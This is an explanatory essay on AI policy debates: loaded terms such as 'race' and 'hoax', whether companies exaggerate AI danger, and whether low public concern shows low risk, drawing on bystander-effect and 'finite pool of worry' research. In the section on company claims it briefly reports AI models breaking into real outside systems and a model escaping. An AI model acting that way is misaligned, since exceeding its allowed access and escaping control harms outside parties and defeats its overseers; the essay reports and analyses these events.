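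*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which people in seven countries compared hypothetical sets of AI rules whose features varied at random. They tended to prefer rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and international rules over national ones. This is further evidence that coordinated restraint is popular, though respondents didn't have to live with the rules they chose.

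### Race, hoax and pacing

Politicians and companies choose their words as carefully as pollsters do. The claim that a pause helps less careful developers rests on five premises, and several common terms imply that at least one of them is settled.

| Term | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Race | Rivals will keep going (premise 1), and whoever finishes first wins (premise 4) |
| Rogue or bad actor | Whoever continues will ignore the rules (premise 1) and be less careful (premise 3) |
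| Hoax | There is no danger, so safety work gains nothing (premise 5) |
| Doomer | People who want to slow down are gloomy by nature, so the time would be wasted (premise 5) |
| Pause | The halt will be short enough for the leader to restart in time (against premise 2) |
| Pacing | Developers can slow down without losing the lead (against premise 2) and will use the time well (against premise 5) |

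The word "race" has probably had the most influence. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. People who believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety and distrust offers of cooperation, and acting on that belief can start a real one.

Companies have often invoked a race with China to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments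 on Trump's AI plan, and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules. Senator Ted Cruz made a similar argument in 2025, promising to "outrace" China instead of burdening developers with European-style regulations, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

Transformer has its own perspective, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for work on catastrophic risks from AI. The article, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that China isn't racing toward AGI because the country's most comprehensive AI plan never mentions AGI. This usefully corrects the idea of a single national effort to get there first. But Moonshot and other Chinese companies are only months behind the American frontier, so there is competition whatever the Chinese government calls it.

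There is some evidence that describing AI development as a race makes cooperation harder. In the summer of 2025, the researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is one person's account, but it matches what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted.

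"Doomer" fits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, much better than it fits most people who want to slow AI down. Amodei expects AI to bring enormous benefits, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent expects humanity to survive. Other labels also make the worry sound irrational. *Big bang, low bar* objects to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives", and to a *Washington Post* article quoting critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Hoes herself called extinction warnings "sci-fi doom" when she announced her results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post that otherwise welcomed the results, objected to the phrase. If anything, her wording makes the findings more convincing, because they contradicted a criticism of the warnings that she might have been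 expected to believe.

On September 14, 2026, Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. That claim is hard to combine with warnings about reckless rivals. If AI can't destroy humanity, a careless Chinese developer can't destroy it with AI either, and the only remaining fear is that China will win. By early November, Trump was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

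His policy changed much less than his reasons. In September he denied that there was much to prevent, which makes premise 5 true by default. In November he accepted some danger, and his main objection was the harm of falling behind, which depends on premises 1, 2 and 4. Supporters of a pause can argue more productively with his November position, because evidence about leads and catch-up times could in principle change his mind.

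Supporters of slowing down also choose gentle words. "Pause" sounds shorter than "ban", although the Future of Life Institute's survey used it for a halt with no end date. "Pacing" sounds gentler still, though none of these polls tested it. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred "guardrails" to a ban by three to one. The word "guardrails" doesn't imply slowing down, so a politician can promise them without saying whether anyone will have to.

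### Whether companies exaggerate the danger

Some critics think AI companies warn about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Emily Bender made this charge against the 2023 letter. A related charge is regulatory capture, where companies shape rules to suit themselves, for example by asking for safety tests that small competitors can't afford. David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025.

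The charge that warnings about AI are marketing is plausible, because a warning can also advertise a product. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model only to a vetted group of defenders, on the grounds that it could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The warning benefited Anthropic by showing potential customers how capable the model was, but it was also true, as AISI's tests found a very large jump in hacking ability.

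Marketing can't explain why so many researchers with nothing to sell are also worried. AI Impacts found such fears in 2016, years before ChatGPT was released, though some researchers may have picked up theirs from the companies.

The case for regulatory capture is weaker for the industry as a whole. SB 1047 would have required safety tests only for models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have applied to the largest developers and not to small ones. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Transformer reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates who support a "pro-AI agenda". This spending would make little sense for companies that wanted strict rules to protect them from competition.

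Anthropic is a better target because it does ask for testing and limits that a large company can afford more easily than a small one. When Sacks later advised Anthropic to slow down without asking for anything in return, he was in effect challenging it to prove that it was sincere. Its six-week delay in November partly met that challenge, although the delay set the company back by only a few days of progress.

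Some evidence also supports the opposite charge, that companies play the danger down. In August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause, about two weeks before disclosing that it already had. A company can easily exaggerate one danger and minimize another, because warnings about future superintelligence make it look important, while reports of a model escaping last month make it look careless.

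Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the threat from rivals. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

A company's statements are most believable when they could hurt it. Anthropic, for example, risked lawsuits, new regulation and losing its customers' trust when it admitted that its models had broken into real outside systems. Warnings about China need more checking when they come from a company that wants public money or fewer rules, because such warnings help it get what it wants.

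## Whether low concern is evidence of low risk

Most Americans say AI worries them, so the argument that AI poses little risk because the public is unconcerned starts from a false premise. But few voters rank AI among their top issues, and concern could fall. If it did, would that show that the danger is small, or that it can wait?

The argument from knowledge and the argument from priorities are separate. The first is that people would tend to worry more if AI were dangerous, so low concern is evidence of low risk. The second is that people can reasonably deal with nearer problems first, even if AI is dangerous.

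### What calm can show

Suppose that before looking at any polls, someone puts the chance that AI is very dangerous at 10 percent. She thinks that if AI were safe, there would be an 80 percent chance that the public was calm and a 20 percent chance that it was alarmed. She also thinks people are good at noticing danger, so if AI were very dangerous, there would be a 90 percent chance that the public was alarmed.

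If AI is dangerous in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, and the public is calm in 10 of those and in 720 of the 900 safe worlds, then the public is calm in 730 worlds overall. In this example, finding that the public is calm lowers the chance that AI is dangerous from 10 percent to 10 in 730, or about 1.4 percent.

But if people would notice a real danger only 30 percent of the time, they would be calm in 70 of the 100 dangerous worlds, and her estimate would hardly change. The table shows how much she learns from the public's mood, depending on how often people notice a real danger.

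| Chance of public alarm if AI is dangerous | Her estimate of the danger if the public is calm | Her estimate if the public is alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 22% |
| 30% | 8.9% | 14% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, people are alarmed equally often whether or not there is any danger, so their reaction tells her nothing about the danger. The same is true for supporters of a pause who cite public alarm. Polls show that most of the public is concerned, which is awkward for opponents who cite public calm, because anyone who trusts the public to notice danger should be troubled by that concern.

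### Sitting in the smoke

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how people react to a possible danger when others nearby seem relaxed. They had students fill out questionnaires while white smoke came into the room through a vent. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the main results in his 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

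That 10 percent was one person out of ten. The other nine kept working on their questionnaires for the full six minutes, according to Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants, and in five of the groups nobody reported the smoke. If all three had behaved as people did when alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98 percent of groups.

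The students who stayed said they had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapor or smog, according to the original paper, which Grace (2021) quotes in a critique of Yudkowsky's essay. Two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Latané and Darley thought it more likely that people are slower to see something as dangerous when those around them are calm. The difference matters for polls because an anonymous survey lets frightened people admit their fear, but people who have explained the danger away will sincerely report that they aren't worried.

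Later research supports a weaker version of the result. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others made people less likely to help in an emergency. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation, so if half of people would help when alone, a little over a third would help with others present.

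The effect was smaller when people saw the situation as dangerous. The Psychologist describes an earlier experiment by Fischer's group in which a man became violent toward a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 percent of people who were alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. Fischer and colleagues think people recognize dangerous emergencies as real more quickly and clearly.

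The argument from knowledge is therefore fairly good for obvious dangers. If nobody runs from a building, it probably isn't on fire. But the danger from AI looks more like smoke that might be steam, since even experts disagree about it. People who can't judge the danger for themselves have more reason to look at how everyone else is behaving.

Grace points out that the experiment doesn't prove that groups react too little. The smoke was harmless, so the students who stayed in their seats were right. A group has more information than one person, and people on their own may be too easily frightened.

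If a student asked about the smoke, the actors were to say only "I dunno," which prevented the discussion that would usually follow. In ordinary life, Grace argues, somebody asks whether anyone else can smell burning, somebody else gets up to look, and concern builds or fades as they talk. Once one person has left, it is less embarrassing for the next to follow. The experiment resembled the situation with AI more closely in 2017 than it does now, because thousands of researchers and company employees have since said publicly that they are worried.

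### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to argue that nobody should wait for a clear sign that AGI is close. In his view, someone who sees smoke seeping under a door has better reason to believe in a fire than someone who only hears an alarm. The alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. There would be many signs, but people could always argue about what they meant.

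Part of his case comes from the history of technology. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. If a field's leading experts can be this wrong, the general public has little chance of knowing better.

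Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the breakthrough is near or fifty years away. People have confidently said "fifty years" in both cases, so he doesn't treat it as a sign that the breakthrough is near. His argument puts the public close to the last row of the table. He also predicts that any public panic would be "uncorrelated with real timelines except by total coincidence", so someone who agrees with him can't use today's polls as evidence of danger.

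His prediction about milestones has held up fairly well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as abilities that people once expected to show that AGI was imminent. AI acquired these abilities, but most people didn't draw that conclusion. The same page suggests a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as the kind of event that could serve as an alarm if people agreed on it beforehand. AI reached that standard in 2025, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is.

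The AI researcher Oren Etzioni was more hopeful, and proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would warn people before AGI arrived. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post replying to him, objects that canaries help only if they appear long enough before AGI. A warning one year ahead is little use if the safety work takes five years.

Grace disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about whether people need an alarm. She doubts that even real fire alarms work as he describes. In a filmed rerun of part of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and left readily when a person in a vest told them to.

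She also lists dangers that people acted on even though no single event had convinced everyone. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and investigated, and in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that the danger was real. Bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Concern about recombinant DNA also began with a few people, and other scientists opposed them until the end. These cases show that societies can respond to ambiguous evidence, but not that they usually respond in time. If alarms are rare for every kind of risk, that may be one reason people handle so many risks badly.

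In Pew's polls of Americans, concern about AI jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT but has hardly changed overall since the summer of 2023. In that time, AI has gone from GPT-4 to models so good at hacking that Anthropic gave one only to vetted defenders. Perhaps people in 2023 already expected something like this. But if concern stays level while AI becomes more dangerous, it isn't a very good measure of risk.

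Grace's most practical suggestion is that people can build alarms. Someone who writes a fire policy months before any fire doesn't look frightened, and whoever follows it later can say they are only obeying the rules. AI companies' safety frameworks can work the same way. OpenAI's August pause, for example, came soon after a model seemed to reach a level of hacking ability that the company had defined in advance, so nobody had to wait for the public to notice the risk.

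### Worry and attention

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis from psychology could explain why so few voters rank AI first. The idea is that people can only worry so much, so when one threat grows, they worry less about others. Researchers had an unusually good chance to test this during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people almost everywhere had a huge new worry at the same time.

For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. The average answer didn't change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, which asked about the threat to respondents and their families, it fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Even after three months of lockdown, 55 percent thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future,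 and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

People did talk about climate change less. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in its first six months. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, similarly found that as people in the United States, Italy and China worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less.

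Some studies seem to support the hypothesis. In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. But tweets are a better measure of attention than of worry. The link was also strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years, according to *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025).

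Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, describe mixed evidence on whether other crises reduce concern about climate change. Concern seems to have fallen in Britain and the United States during the recession after 2008, and slightly in Norway during the pandemic, but it rose in several other European countries. In their own survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in late 2023, more than half said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49 percent were rather or very worried about suffering bad weather linked to climate change within three years.

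Americans' low ranking of AI among election issues seems to reflect limited attention rather than limited worry. In 2026, the economy and a conflict with Iran could easily have pushed AI down the list without making anyone think it was safer. Similarly, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about AI causing extinction didn't consistently make people worry less about its immediate harms.

Limited attention can still affect policy. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment in which Europeans were less supportive of climate policies when the message also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression. A politician who sees support for AI rules fall during a war might conclude that voters no longer fear AI, when their attention has only shifted to the war.

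Personal experience also affects how dangerous something seems. Błaszczyk and Dyczek review studies in which people who had been through floods or heat waves saw climate change as a more immediate threat. The effect is small on average and often doesn't lead to different behavior. Even a few unusually warm days can make people more concerned about global warming, although such days are almost no evidence about the world's climate.

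This makes the public a better judge of some AI risks than others. Many people have had their data stolen or read a fake news story, and Annenberg's respondents were more negative about AI's effect on privacy than on any other subject. Nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI. If experience is one of the main ways people come to feel that a danger is real, they would probably feel fairly calm about such a catastrophe whether or not it was coming.

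### Misplaced calm and misplaced fear

In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Grace reports that some diners wanted to finish their meals and others left only because somebody dragged them out. One explanation is that people didn't want to leave without paying, though she isn't sure how well the evidence supports it. The dead were close to a fire escape, so they had probably tried to leave eventually. But for at least a few minutes, anyone in the restaurant who looked around to judge the danger would have seen other people eating.

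High public concern can be just as mistaken as low concern. In 1998, the medical journal *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about 12 children, which suggested a possible link between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Newspapers and politicians spread the fear for years. In England, the share of two-year-olds given the vaccine fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to 80 percent in 2003–04. Large studies found no link, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. By then, measles was spreading continuously in England and Wales again.

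The vaccine scare is a serious problem for anyone who treats public alarm as evidence. Parents acted on their worry rather than just reporting it to a pollster. They turned down a vaccine, which put their own children at risk, and they were still wrong. Most couldn't check the science and relied on newspapers and other parents. Most people are in a similar position with AI.

Grace thinks unfounded fear is common, and suggests that it often spreads through political groups. If one party adopts a worry, its members approve of each other for expressing it, and mockery from the other side hardly matters. Something like this may be happening with AI. In YouGov's polls, liberals have become much more worried since 2023 about AI ending humanity, while conservatives have hardly changed. Both groups live with the same AI, so at least one group's concern must be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

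It also takes only a few seconds to tell a pollster that AI might end humanity, and the answer commits nobody to anything. There is some evidence that such worry affects other opinions. *Credible Threat*, a study of coronavirus and climate change, found that people who saw a greater threat were more willing to have the government spend money on research to reduce it, even after accounting for their politics. But supporting public spending in a survey also takes little effort and doesn't commit the respondent to anything.

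We can't learn much about people's fear of AI by watching what they do instead of listening to what they say. Few Americans have changed their lives because of AI, even among the quarter or so of voters who think it will probably cause extinction. Someone who fears a burglar can buy a lock, but the bus driver from the earlier example can't buy anything that would protect her from a superintelligent system, so she behaves much the same whether she expects one or not.

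### When a low priority is reasonable

Her lack of influence also gives her good reason to put other things first. Spending an evening writing to a senator about AI would barely change the risk, while driving an extra shift would let her pay the rent. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, similarly suggests that pressing daily problems can reduce anxiety about the climate, especially for people whose lives are already hard.

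Another good reason for low concern is trust that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Passengers don't inspect an aircraft's engines before boarding, because they know that mechanics do. This explanation fits AI badly, though, since most adults think the government has done too little to regulate it. Such trust can also go wrong when everyone assumes that someone else will act. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* lists this among Latané and Darley's explanations for why people in groups fail to help.

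A government that copies its citizens' priorities makes a different mistake, because it can reduce the risk far more than any one of them can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $2.6 billion safety program would cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.1 percentage points. If one of America's roughly 260 million adults gave $10 toward it, her gift would lower that chance by about one in 260 billion, so she could reasonably spend the money on something else. But if every adult gave $10, the chance would fall by one in a thousand. Most people would consider that worth $10, including many who would never have given it alone.

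Governments also do many things that hardly any voter names as a top issue. Few people choose a president based on air traffic control policy, but they expect someone to be running air traffic control. A low ranking may mean only that people want a problem handled without having to think about it.

Public concern can also come too late. Yudkowsky borrows Stuart Russell's observation that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing now. Most families would still worry more about rent that month, and for most of the next thirty years. If preparation takes ten years and the aliens become voters' top concern only two years before they land, a government that waits for voters will start eight years late.

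People who put something off also tend to keep putting it off. When Yudkowsky's research institute was short of money, he noticed that those who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He recommends that anyone who intends to work on AI safety later spend a couple of hours every six months writing down their best current plan. A government could similarly decide in advance what would make it act and who would be responsible.

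The argument from priorities is stronger when it is about what government should do less of, because officials have limited time even if citizens can worry about any number of things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make its documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. If a ministry moves eight of its ten AI specialists to work on extinction, people who have lost a job or a loan to a faulty algorithm can fairly object to having to wait.

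The public support a policy needs also depends on how much voters must give up for it. Outside testing of a few companies' models would barely affect most voters, so a government can require it without much public enthusiasm. A long pause could delay medicines and economic growth for everyone. Voters who rank AI ninth may well support the testing but refuse to give up much for a pause, and a government that imposed one anyway might not be able to sustain it.
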